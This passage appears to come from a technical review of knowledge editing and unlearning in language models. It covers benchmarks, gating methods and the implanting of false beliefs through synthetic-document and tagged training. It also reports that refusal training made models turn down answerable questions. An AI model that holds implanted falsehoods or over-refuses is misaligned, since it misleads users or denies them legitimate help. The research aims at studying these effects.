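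Sutradhar and Roger also show that it is hard to confine a claim to its context. Models trained only on the tagged documents still gave the false answers at a rate of 0.56 when the prompt had no tag, and the rate rose to 0.77 at higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step of training). To prevent this, they added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one, and trained the model to answer as the original model had. They also included some documents with true claims in the tag. Even with this mixture, the model avoided the false claims without the tag only at the lowest of three learning rates. These extra examples may have contributed as much as the tag to the tagged model's better separation score.

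The lesson probably applies to belief and fiction too. If a model sees a claim only inside a context, it has no examples showing that the claim is limited to that context. The training data should therefore also include questions outside the context, with their unchanged answers.

This research aimed, in one way, for the opposite of what an engineer wants here. The original model often went along with a claim in the tag but almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. The researchers counted those answers as failures and, in a further stage of training, rewarded the model only when it used the claim without naming the source. This makes sense for testing how a model behaves when it has a false belief. But an answer that begins "according to the prompt" keeps the claim separate from the model's own view, as a good answer about Ptolemy or Lovecraft would. Training a model to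 stop naming its source in this one setting might make it worse at attributing claims elsewhere, which would be worth checking.

They also looked for signs that the model internally treats the claim as false, using a method that translates a model's internal states into words. They counted how many of the ten most likely words were ones like "false" or "mistaken". Just after reading a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 for a true one. The model trained with tags averaged 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones. An SDF model averaged 0.006 for the claim it was trained on but 0.324 for false claims implanted in other models, so it could still recognize other falsehoods, though apparently less strongly than the original model. This is consistent with the real-or-fictional results, in which SDF weakened the model's doubts about invented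 things without removing them.

### When the model calls the new fact fictional

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, when a model treats the new fact as fiction and returns to its old answer to a plain question. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure when edited models reasoned before answering.

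A separate model wrote a background story for each edit, usually as a news article. The model being edited then generated questions that need the new fact as one step, such as asking for the slogan of the company that a newly appointed chief executive runs. One copy of the model, the teacher, answered these questions with the story in its prompt. A second copy, the student, learned to give the same answers, in about 90% of cases without the story in its prompt. This pushes the student to store the new fact in its weights. Some students learned from the teacher's final answers alone, and others also learned from its written reasoning.

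The table gives results for Qwen3 32B on MQuAKE-CF, a set of counterfactual edits. The multi-step questions depend on one or more edited facts.

| Qwen3 32B (% correct) | Edited fact, immediate answer | Edited fact, after reasoning | Multi-step question, immediate answer | Multi-step question, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Stories, trained on answers | 98.6 | 72.3 | 89.0 | 43.6 |
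| Stories, trained on reasoning too | – | 97.9 | – | 83.0 |

Reasoning usually helps a model with multi-step questions, but here it roughly halved the score of the model trained on answers, from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case, the model recalled the edited claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had been married to the film director Vishal Bhardwaj, but called it "fictional", fell back on its original training, and got the question wrong. There was good reason to doubt the claim, since Thaw died in 1947, before Bhardwaj was born.

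Gao and colleagues blame the implausibility of the edits, and their other results support this. They built a second dataset of realistic changes, such as a country getting a new head of government, with invented people in the new roles. On this set, reasoning did not lower the score on multi-step questions, which was 93.8% without it and 94.4% with it. Llama 3.1 70B, which writes much shorter reasoning, lost only about 6 points on the counterfactual set. Most real updates and corrections are plausible, so this problem should affect them less than the falsehoods that researchers use to test editing methods.

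When the researchers gave the teacher a bare statement of the new fact instead of the story, its reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user wanted it to use the fact despite its conflict with real-world knowledge. Students that learned from this reasoning mostly failed to learn the fact. On the realistic set, they gave the new answer to only 10.5% of direct questions, compared with 100% for students whose teacher had seen the story.

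This helps explain what happened when Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend. In both experiments, the model learned from examples in which it went along with a claim it did not accept, and afterwards it did not assert the claim as its own. In the pretending experiment, the false account was always in the prompt, so the model might simply have read it there. That explanation is less likely in this experiment, because the student usually couldn't see the fact. The evidence is still limited, but it suggests that training a model on text that states a claim teaches it something different from training it on examples in which it plays along with one.

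Background stories can also help with belief questions by explaining how people came to be wrong. One edit names T. S. Eliot as the author of *The Witcher*, a fantasy book series by Andrzej Sapkowski. A reader can't tell from that fact alone whether anyone ever thought otherwise. In the story, Sapkowski admits in October 2026 that he took the main character from a lost manuscript Eliot wrote in the 1920s. A reader can work out that Eliot was the author all along and that people before 2026 credited Sapkowski. An edited model that had learned the whole story should be able to answer both "Who wrote *The Witcher*?" and "Who did readers in 2020 think had written it?"

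A model that dismisses the edit as fictional would get the second question right for the wrong reason, since its old answer is also the correct answer about readers in 2020. So, as with dates, a correct framed answer means little unless the model, using the same amount of reasoning, also gives the new answer to the plain question. A model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 97.6% of direct questions when it answered at once, but to only 35.5% when it reasoned first. A tester who asked the plain questions without reasoning and the framed ones with it could mistake a failed edit for a well-contained one.

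Gao and colleagues also noticed that their models occasionally applied new knowledge where it didn't belong. Some edited models may therefore reject the new fact in some answers and overuse it in others.

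## What a model should still say after unlearning

A fact edit gives a model a new answer, which can then turn up in the wrong context. Unlearning often removes an answer without supplying another, so when a user asks what someone believed or what a novel says, the model may refuse, write gibberish or make something up. Whether a refusal is the right response depends on why the engineer removed the knowledge.

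### The reason for the removal

Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her home address from its model. The removal should also cover the question "Where does her brother think she lives?" Although this question is about a belief, the answer reveals her address if her brother is right.

A working recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous when a character in a story recites it, so unlearning should remove it from fiction too. But the model can still say that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because knowing this doesn't help anyone make sarin.

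Unlearning a falsehood should not stop a model from discussing it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. If an engineer edits a model to stop it from asserting that link, the model should still be able to explain what Wakefield claimed, why some parents then refused the vaccine, and what was wrong with the paper. Otherwise it would be little help to a parent who had just heard the claim from a friend.

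If a publisher asks for a novel's text to be removed, the aim is usually to stop the model from reproducing it. The title, author and reviews are facts about the book and should stay. A short plot summary should probably stay too, although some publishers may want more removed.

The strict definition of unlearning, that the model should behave as if trained only on the retain set, doesn't settle these cases. A model trained on articles debunking the vaccine claim, and on none asserting it, would still be able to describe the claim, which is the right result for a falsehood. But suppose an engineer puts a directory containing the woman's address in the forget set and leaves a newspaper report that quotes it in the retain set. A model that met the definition perfectly would still be able to give her address. The engineer therefore has to decide what the removal is for before sorting documents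 into the two sets.

Kale and Harris (2026) similarly argue in *ConceptGuard* that deleting specific records suits privacy, while safety usually requires the model to keep a concept and use it differently in different contexts. Knowledge of chemical synthesis, for example, can be harmful in one setting and necessary in a classroom or a factory.

### When the target is a work of fiction

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), one of the earliest attempts to make a language model forget something specific, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books by swapping names. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that for text beginning "Harry studies at", the method has the original model continue "Jon studies at" instead. The model might then favour "Cambridge" where it would have written "Hogwarts". The method trains a copy of the model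 to make the same predictions after "Harry studies at", which weakens the link between Harry and Hogwarts. Other names in the text keep their associations because the method doesn't replace them.

A plain question about a fact is usually different from a question about a story, but "Where does Harry Potter go to school?" is both. An engineer can't remove the plain answer and keep the fictional one, so has to distinguish what happens in the books from facts about the books, such as who wrote them.

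Swapping names doesn't by itself separate what the model should forget from what it should keep. If the training text included "Harry Potter was created by", the swap would weaken the link to J. K. Rowling just as it weakens the link to Hogwarts. The same could happen to the book titles, which all contain the hero's name. So what the model keeps depends on which sentences the engineer trains it on and which names the engineer replaces.

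The original evaluation of Harry Potter unlearning doesn't seem to have checked whether the model kept real-world facts about the books. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the evaluation measured forgetting with 300 prompts about the Harry Potter universe and retention with general datasets such as WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test common sense, so a model that had forgotten who wrote the books could have passed.

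Liu and colleagues defined a task for this kind of selectivity, called *targeted unlearning*. Given a target and some documents about it, the model should unlearn the information about the target and retain everything else in the documents. One of their targets is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau, in Holstein. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to give his birthplace but should still be able to give Rantzau's location, even though both facts come from the same document.

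They also changed the method to average the original model's predictions over 20 replacement names instead of using one, because facts about Wattenbach affect both the content of a text about him and how the model continues it. Averaging over many other people's lives removes that influence and leaves what the model can predict from the sentence alone. If a prediction contains the replacement's name, they change it back to the original name, because models trained with the 2023 method sometimes switched to a different person partway through a passage. They also tell the original model to use what it knows about the replacement, which helps when a swap creates a contradiction, such as Alan Turing being born in 1819.

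In tests with 100 lesser-known people as targets, the resulting Llama 2 7B models indicated that the information was unavailable in over 90% of their answers about those people, although Liu and colleagues had not trained the models on refusals. A flatter set of predictions seems to make "I don't know" a more likely answer.

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using one replacement name matched a model retrained without the target more closely than using 20 did, but using 20 made admissions of ignorance more common. An engineer who has to meet the strict definition might therefore use one name, while one who mainly wants to avoid invented answers might use 20.

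### Facts close to the target

Jin and colleagues built RWKU to test whether a model can unlearn one of 200 famous people without losing related knowledge. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. To test related knowledge with *neighbour questions*, they used popularity and GPT-4 to choose related people and things from the links on each person's Wikipedia page, then generated 11,379 questions that the tested model could already answer.

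Every method tested on Llama 3 8B did some damage to these neighbours. When all of the model's weights were trained, gradient ascent lowered the neighbour score from 90.7 to 79.0 out of 100, and negative preference optimization (NPO) lowered it to 72.6. NPO also made the model forget more, lowering the score on the targets from 79.6 to 26.2, compared with 41.9 for gradient ascent.

Training the model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about the target lowered its score on neighbour questions from 85.3 to 45.6. On fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same kind of fact, the score fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model evidently still had much of the knowledge but had learned to refuse questions too readily. A tester who asked framed questions in only one format could easily mistake a refusal for lost knowledge.

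The Jack Torrance question is about a different fact on a related subject, so it doesn't test the removed fact in another context. King published several novels, including *The Long Walk*, as Richard Bachman, and this became public in 1985. If an engineer removes the fact that King wrote *The Long Walk*, the model can still correctly answer "Who did readers in 1980 think had written *The Long Walk*?" with "Richard Bachman". RWKU has no separate score for questions like this.

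When Jin and colleagues put a target fact in another context, they treat the prompt as an attack. Some prompts ask the model to play a historian or a scientist, and others add background information before the question. A model passes if it doesn't give the fact. This scoring is sensible for private information, but it would penalize a model for correctly reporting a falsehood that someone once believed.

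*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests the boundary of a removal in more detail. Its benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, it lists 25 facts to forget and tests each in several ways. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986". If any of these questions elicits the fact, the model has not forgotten it.

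The facts a model should keep fall into 16 levels of closeness to the topic. The closest include the year of *Challenger*'s first flight, and more distant ones concern other missions and accidents. Other questions share only a form or a word with the forgotten facts, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or how deep the Challenger Deep is in feet. After training on a simpler set of examples, most models failed when asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. RMU was triggered by every capitalized "Challenger" but not by the word in lower case.

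The choice of training examples made a large difference. After gradient ascent with a retain-set loss on the simpler set, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 23.8% of the questions it should still answer, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. With SUITE's training examples, it answered 45.2% and also forgot more of the target facts. After NPO, the model revealed 96% of the target facts with the simpler set and 12% with SUITE's, but it kept no more of its other knowledge. RMU failed with both sets, since for every target fact, at least one version of the question still got the model to reveal it.

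Peleg and colleagues also developed JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse questions about the topic while matching the original model's predictions elsewhere. After JensUn++ removed the four topics in sequence from Llama 3.2 3B, testers could extract 3% of the target facts, down from 95%. Accuracy on the closest retained facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. With the four other methods in this comparison, it fell to between 17.3% and 30.7%.

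Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set in effect defines what a method forgets. SUITE's own retain set has no category for reports of what people believed. Peleg and colleagues chose the Salem trials as a topic because they are an isolated episode whose removal should have few side effects. The trials would be an interesting case for such a category, because almost everything people did in them depended on what they believed about witches. Whether a model should still describe those beliefs depends on why someone would want it to forget the trials.

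### Removing a fact by installing a false one

Some methods make a model forget the true answer by teaching it a false one. The original name swap does something like this when it replaces Hogwarts with Cambridge. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with methods that suppress the answer or train the model to refuse. They used RWKU's famous people as unlearning targets, then tested the models on HaluEval, a general fabrication benchmark unrelated to those people.

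| Llama 3 8B | Correct about targets (%) | Correct about other facts (%) | Free of fabrication on HaluEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.3 | 92.1 | 70.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8 | 79.3 | 65.7 |
| NPO | 35.1 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Training on refusals | 51.7 | 74.1 | 85.1 |
| Training on false passages | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Preferring false passages to true ones (DPO) | 36.8 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
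| Preferring false answers to true ones (AltPO) | 28.1 | 52.8 | 45.4 |

All three methods that used falsehoods made the model much more likely to fabricate on unrelated material. They also made it forget more of its other knowledge. With ordinary training on false passages, the model lost 1.3 points of accuracy on other facts for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.28 for gradient ascent. In repeat tests on Mistral 7B, false replacement again did the most damage by both measures. Refusal training's high HaluEval score is less impressive because refusing too often probably helps on that benchmark. The same training slightly lowered Mistral 7B's score.

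Part of the problem is that the false passages contradict each other. One may give King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, so training pulls the weights in different directions. Ye and colleagues wrote a consistent false biography for each person and generated new passages from it. Training on these passages lowered accuracy about the targets to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% for the inconsistent ones. Accuracy on other facts stayed at about 57%, so consistency didn't restore the other knowledge that had been lost. When only 90% of the passages were consistent, the model forgot the targets no better than it did with the original set.

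False replacement also causes a problem that the other methods avoid, because teaching the model a new answer can affect its answers to framed questions. A model trained to say that King was born in Beijing might also say that his mother believed he was born there. Removing a fact for privacy doesn't require this, since a refusal protects the true birthplace without making up a belief for anyone.

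### When the prompt contains the forgotten fact

A user may give a model a document containing information the model has unlearned and ask what the document says. For example, a company might have removed a customer's income from the model's weights, but the customer can still upload their tax return and ask about it. This is a framed question whose answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to read it.

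In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning often also takes away a model's ability to use the forgotten information when the prompt supplies it. They used six methods to remove 5% of TOFU's invented authors from two models, then asked about those authors with and without the answer in the prompt. With the answer in the prompt, Gemma 2B's performance fell to nearly zero after gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain-set loss, or RMU. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage, but each still removed over 15.5% of the original performance. UNDIAL trains the model toward altered word probabilities for the forgotten text instead of simply penalizing that text. On Qwen3 8B, every method except UNDIAL caused losses between 13.4% and 100%.

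In one example, the prompt mentions that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and then asks where she grew up. The NPO model answered Tokyo and described that city's geology. The RMU model repeated a meaningless fragment.

Peng and colleagues think that methods which penalize the forgotten answer also make the model less likely to write the same words when it is copying them from the prompt. Their remedy adds a term to the training objective:

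`−λf · L(forget) + λr · L(retain) + λc · C`

Training minimizes the whole expression. L is the loss, and the first two terms are the usual ones for the forget and retain sets. C is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. KL divergence measures how much the predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. The λs are weights that the engineer chooses. The model learns to answer as it used to when the prompt contains the fact, and to forget the fact otherwise.

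Another language model assigned the scores in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. A good method scores low when the prompt omits the fact and high when the prompt includes it.

| Model and method | Without the fact: standard | Without the fact: added term | With the fact: standard | With the fact: added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
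| Gemma 2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU improved the most and still forgot almost perfectly. NPO forgot slightly less with the added term, which might matter if the removal is legally required. Without the added term, UNDIAL scored well on Qwen3 partly because it forgot less, since it still scored 0.38 when the prompt did not contain the fact.

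The test questions come from the same forget set that the added term trains on, so some of the near-perfect scores may reflect practice on those questions. But the improvement extended beyond the exact wording. In one example, the corrected RMU model answered from a paraphrase and from a passage where it had to work out the author's full name from its parts. Peng and colleagues also tried longer passages, irrelevant text and conflicting statements. Scores fell as the passages became harder to use, but the added term still helped.

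A standard method that fails here would presumably do no better when the model has to recall a report of the fact from memory. But success here doesn't show that the model could remember what someone else once said about Hina Ameen, because it can read Karachi in the prompt and repeat it. In principle, the same kind of term could protect questions about who believed a falsehood, with the original model's answers as the target, but Peng and colleagues didn't try this.

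### Harmful and harmless uses of a concept

Kale and Harris test whether a model can lose one use of a concept and keep another. The ConceptGuard dataset has 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful response written by GPT-3.5, which goes in the forget set, and a harmless question and answer about the same concept, which goes in the retain set. GPT-5 wrote the harmless examples to be similar to the harmful ones in length and structure.

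Another language model scores the unlearned model's answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. For each concept, the *separation score* is

`helpfulness on harmless questions − harmfulness on harmful questions`

and the overall score is the average, weighted by the number of questions. A model that refuses everything scores about zero, because it is neither harmful nor helpful. A model that answers everything fully also scores about zero. Only a model that treats the two uses differently can score close to 1.

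The researchers first trained each model on both halves, so that it had something to unlearn, and then applied an unlearning method. For comparison, they trained one copy on the harmless half alone and another on the harmless half plus refusals to the harmful prompts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| After training on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
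| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half and refusals only | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model safe mostly by making it useless. RMU got halfway to matching the model that had never seen the harmful examples. It did better on larger Qwen 2.5 models, with separation rising from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Results also varied a lot between concepts. Automation was one of the easiest to separate on the smallest Qwen model for three of the four methods, but one of the hardest on Llama for all four.

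This complicates the lesson from SUITE, because all of the methods here trained on harmless examples of the concepts they were meant to preserve and still only partly separated the two uses. Good contrasting examples may be necessary but not enough. But Kale and Harris used the same untuned training settings for every method, so better settings might have improved the separation somewhat. Stylistic differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 could have made the two halves easier to tell apart than they would be in practice.

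Kale and Harris paired their contexts by what a user intends to do with the answer. A question about a confidence trick in a novel, or about why its victims believed it, doesn't clearly belong to either half of a pair. Pairing would still suit a test of such questions. A researcher could ask a model whether a false claim is true and pair that with a question about who believed it.

### Reporting a narrative without endorsing it

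Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, come closest to testing this, but they score it the other way round. They tried to stop models from reproducing two narratives that fact-checkers and disinformation monitors had identified. One presents NATO's expansion as having forced Russia into war against Ukraine. The other presents the United States as exploiting Taiwan and likely to abandon it. Their test, LENS, asks about each narrative in four ways:

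| Kind of prompt | Example | Reduction, NATO narrative (%) | Reduction, Taiwan narrative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Explain why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade Ukraine | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Attributed | Some commentators claim this. What is the logic of their claim? | 66.4 | 68.1 |
| Contrastive | Compare this explanation with one based on Russia's decision to invade | 69.8 | 58.1 |
| Abstract | Alliance A expands near B, and B attacks C. Describe the causal frame | – | – |

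The percentages show how much unlearning reduced the number of answers that reproduced the narrative, compared with the original model. Makovska and Fletcher report the abstract prompts separately because these instead measure whether the model names the real countries. It rarely did, though it named them slightly more often after unlearning.

They tested four multilingual models with about 12 billion weights each, in up to four languages. For each model, they collected answers to the direct prompts and selected by hand those that gave the narrative the most credibility. These became the forget set. They then trained the model away from those answers with gradient ascent, two versions of it that also use a retain set, or NPO. The models received no better answers to learn from. They saved a copy every ten steps, up to 260, because early copies had changed too little and late ones often wrote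 broken text. To choose between copies, they calculated

`s × (1 − g)²`

where s is the reduction and g is the share of broken answers. For attributed prompts about NATO, s was 0.664 and g was 0.124, which gives 0.51.

The disagreement is over the attributed prompts. Makovska and Fletcher count the 66.4% and 68.1% reductions as success because the effect carried over from the direct prompts. They argue that disinformation often spreads as a recurring explanation that makes a contested claim seem coherent, so removal is incomplete if a model stops asserting that explanation when asked directly but still presents it persuasively when the user mentions "some commentators". Their definition also excludes answers that report the narrative and then reject it or explain that it is unsupported. They treat refusal as a failure too, so a model can't succeed by declining to discuss the subject.

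A correct answer to "What is the logic of their claim?" reports what the commentators argue without endorsing it, just as a model can report what Tombaugh believed without asserting that Pluto is a planet. If the purpose of unlearning is to stop a model from asserting a falsehood, its answer to this question shouldn't have to change. A large drop in performance on this question may mean that the model has become worse at reporting what people think.

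Some of the published answers suggest that this happened. Before unlearning, a Ukrainian-language model called Lapa could summarize the view that NATO expansion caused the war when asked. In an example from partway through training, it didn't summarize the view and replied that Russian aggression caused the war and NATO expansion did not. TAIDE-Gemma, asked to summarize the argument that the United States uses Taiwan for its own ends, wrote instead about the island's semiconductor industry. Lapa's English answer about Taiwan was better. It mentioned the claim that Washington uses Taiwan against China, then gave reasons why Washington was unlikely to abandon the island.

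The automatic labeller can't reliably tell a report from an endorsement, because it reads only the response. It is a small model that judges whether one text implies another, used here to compare each response with short statements endorsing, mentioning or rejecting the narrative. Before unlearning, part of Lapa's summary stated as fact that NATO expansion had caused the war. That is reasonable in a summary the user asked for, but without the request it looks like the model's own opinion. The instruction to answer in one or two sentences also leaves less room for phrases such as "they argue that", which would have helped the labeller.

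Makovska and Fletcher checked the labeller against 381 answers that one person had labelled by hand, but all of them were answers to direct prompts, so its error rate on attributed prompts is unknown. On direct prompts, about a quarter of the answers it marked as reproductions did not meet the strict definition. The published reductions imply that, before unlearning, it marked about 69% of answers to attributed prompts about NATO as reproducing the narrative, compared with 66% for direct prompts. Endorsements are presumably less common when the question already credits the claim to somebody else, so many of the 69% may have been faithful reports.

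The hand-labeling scheme also places an answer in the most serious category if it "reconstructs" the narrative, which any good summary must do. Some prompts classed as direct ask about other people's claims, such as why some people claim that NATO expansion forced Russia into the conflict. Faithful reports could therefore have entered the forget set, and training would have pushed the models away from them. When saved copies were ranked to choose among them, a copy that stopped reporting the narrative also scored higher than one that only stopped endorsing it, because a third of the answers used in the ranking came from attributed prompts.

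These narratives are also harder cases than a claim like Wakefield's, because some scholars defend versions of the NATO argument and the Taiwan narrative is partly a prediction. Makovska and Fletcher do not present suppression as a way to teach models the truth, and they warn that it can affect "legitimate discussion, historical interpretation, or political speech" and that anyone using it in a real product would need human reviewers. A historian who asks how Russian officials justified the invasion needs an accurate account of what they said about NATO, but Makovska and Fletcher's score would be higher for a model that could no longer give one.

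## Choosing a method that can tell contexts apart

An engineer who wants a model to call Pluto a dwarf planet, but still report that Tombaugh thought it was a planet, has three options. A gate can check each question before applying the edit. The model can read the new fact as text, with its date and source, when it answers. Or training can include questions about beliefs, stories and past dates, so that the changed weights give both answers. Researchers have tested these methods on dates at most, not on beliefs or stories.

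### Keeping the edit behind a gate

Gated methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the edit separately. For each question, the gate either applies the edit or lets the original model answer. Suppose the stored edit is "What kind of object is Pluto? A dwarf planet", and a user asks "What kind of object did Tombaugh think Pluto was?" The original model would correctly answer "a planet", so the gate should not apply the edit.

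*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores its edits as a list of texts. A small *scope classifier* compares the question with each edit and estimates the probability that the edit should affect the answer. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers from the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers. The Tombaugh question shares most of its content with the edit, so the classifier might well give it 0.8. The second model's input would then include the words "did Tombaugh think", but it trains only on questions whose answers the edit should change, so it never learns to disregard an edit. When Mitchell and colleagues tested this model on difficult questions that the edits should not have affected, it got 4.2% right.

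The classifier learns from examples of questions inside and outside an edit's scope, so an engineer could add framed questions to the second group. The original tests suggest this would be hard to learn. One edit in the fact-checking set was about American football teams that reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and it should not have affected a claim about 1995 to 2017. The classifier correctly judged 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of closely related ones like this. SERAC needs only about 3 kilobytes per edit, and one trained classifier can serve several models. Training it takes a large collection of example edits.

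GRACE uses a distance instead of a classifier to decide whether an edit applies. For each edit, it stores a key, a value and a radius (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*). The key is the model's internal state at the end of the edited question, just before a chosen layer. The value is a replacement for that layer's output, trained to produce the new answer. When a new question arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key and substitutes the stored value if the distance is less than that key's radius. Because the key comes from the end of the question, unlike ROME's, it can reflect the believer's name wherever the name appears.

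Suppose the Pluto key has a radius of 3 and the Tombaugh question is 2 away from it. The gate opens, and the model answers "a dwarf planet". To fix this, an engineer can enter the Tombaugh question as a second edit with the answer "a planet". Because the two answers differ, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys, which is 1. The Tombaugh question now gets the right answer, but a rewording of the plain question that is 1.5 away from the Pluto key no longer gets the edit.

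GRACE mostly errs by failing to apply an edit when it should, as it did with reworded questions about real updates. Huang and colleagues tested it in Llama 3 on CounterFact records with added dates. It got both the old and new answers right for 34.2% of records, and gave the new answer to only 7.3% of reworded questions. Hartvigsen and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits don't update facts that follow from the edited one. If an edit changes the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. GRACE also made a small question-answering model 1.32 times slower.

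Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy one of the model's weight matrices, W, from a fairly late layer and train only the copy, W′, on the edits. To choose between them, WISE calculates

`Δ(x) = ‖a(x) · (W′ − W)‖`

where a(x) is the input to the matrix for question x. Δ measures how differently the two matrices would respond. Training raises it for edited questions and lowers it for irrelevant ones, and WISE uses the copy whenever Δ exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the lowest Δ of any edit, so one weak edit among a thousand makes the gate easier to open for all of them.

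Suppose the threshold is 12 and the Tombaugh question scores 15. WISE will use the edited matrix, and only the few layers after it can still correct the answer. The irrelevant questions used in training were on other subjects, so nothing in training specifically lowers the score of a framed question about Pluto. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE left all of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions unchanged, compared with 72% without the routing part of the training. This shows that the gate works for unrelated questions, but the test doesn't show whether it works for framed ones. WISE adds only about 3% to the answering time, but in Huang and colleagues' newer tests it hardly changed Llama 3's answers.

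### What opens a gate by mistake

*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares several methods for deciding whether to apply a stored edit to a question. The table shows how often each method withheld the edit from questions it should not affect. In CounterFact, these questions ask about the same relation for other subjects, while in zsRE they often ask about a different relation for the same subject.

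| What the gate compares | Edit correctly withheld, CounterFact (%) | Edit correctly withheld, zsRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's name | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| Subject's name and words for the relation | – | 91.0 |
| Words, using a small trained network | 98.5 | – |
| Overall meaning, using text embeddings | 49.0 | 90.0 |

Matching the subject fails on questions that share the edit's subject but should not receive the edit, and matching the overall meaning often fails on those that share its relation. The Tombaugh question shares both, so it should be harder than either test. A gate also needs to compare the date, the believer or the story. SPIKE compares dates, but no published gate appears to compare believers or stories. The trained network in the table learned partly from questions that name the edited subject but should not receive the edit, and an engineer could add framed questions to that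 training set.

Zhang and Huang's full system, RRDA, inserts the selected edit into the prompt and uses one of two *adapters*, small sets of added weights. The first makes the new answer more likely when the gate opens, and the second favours the old answer when the gate stays shut. On zsRE questions where Llama 3.1 8B should have kept its old answer, the adapters raised the share where it still preferred that answer from 76% to 88%. But the second adapter has no effect on a question that gets through the gate by mistake.

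Even a perfect gate would not be enough for every framed question. Suppose an edit corrects Pluto's mass, and someone asks whether astronomers in 1931 were right about it. The answer should now be no, but the original model still answers yes if the gate stays shut, and GRACE would push the model towards answering with the new mass if it opens.

### Storing the fact as text

A model gets more information from a stored fact with its history than from a gate that only turns an edit on or off. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ERASE, which stores facts this way. Each entry is a sentence with a list of dates and whether the sentence was true or false on each one. When a new document arrives, ERASE retrieves the most similar entries and asks a language model whether the document supports each one, contradicts it or doesn't affect it.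 If the document supports an entry, ERASE adds "true" and the document's date to the entry's history. If the document contradicts the entry, ERASE either adds "false" and the date or rewrites the sentence so that it is true again. It then adds any new facts from the document. When answering a question, the model reads the relevant entries and their histories.

For Pluto, the store could contain "Pluto is a planet: true in 1930, false in 2006" and "Pluto is a dwarf planet: true in 2006". But if ERASE rewrites the first sentence instead of marking it false, the new entry's history starts over and the old classification is lost. An engineer who wants to keep answers about the past should turn rewriting off.

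The dates also come from the documents, which causes trouble with corrections. If a 1931 article gives Pluto the mass of the Earth and a 1978 article contradicts it, the history will read "true in 1931, false in 1978". That fairly summarizes what astronomers thought, but it makes a correction look like an update, as if Pluto had lost most of its mass. A better entry would record separately when the claim was true, if ever, and who believed it when. A model could then answer both "What was Pluto's mass in 1931?" and "What did astronomers in 1931 think it was?"

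In 2024, ERASE answered 7 to 13 percentage points more questions correctly than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral 8x7B, and 6 to 10 points more with Llama 3 8B. The advantage disappeared when the model had to work out how one change affected other facts. The questions were about what was true at the time of asking, with former answers among the wrong options, so the tests didn't measure whether ERASE could still answer questions about the past.

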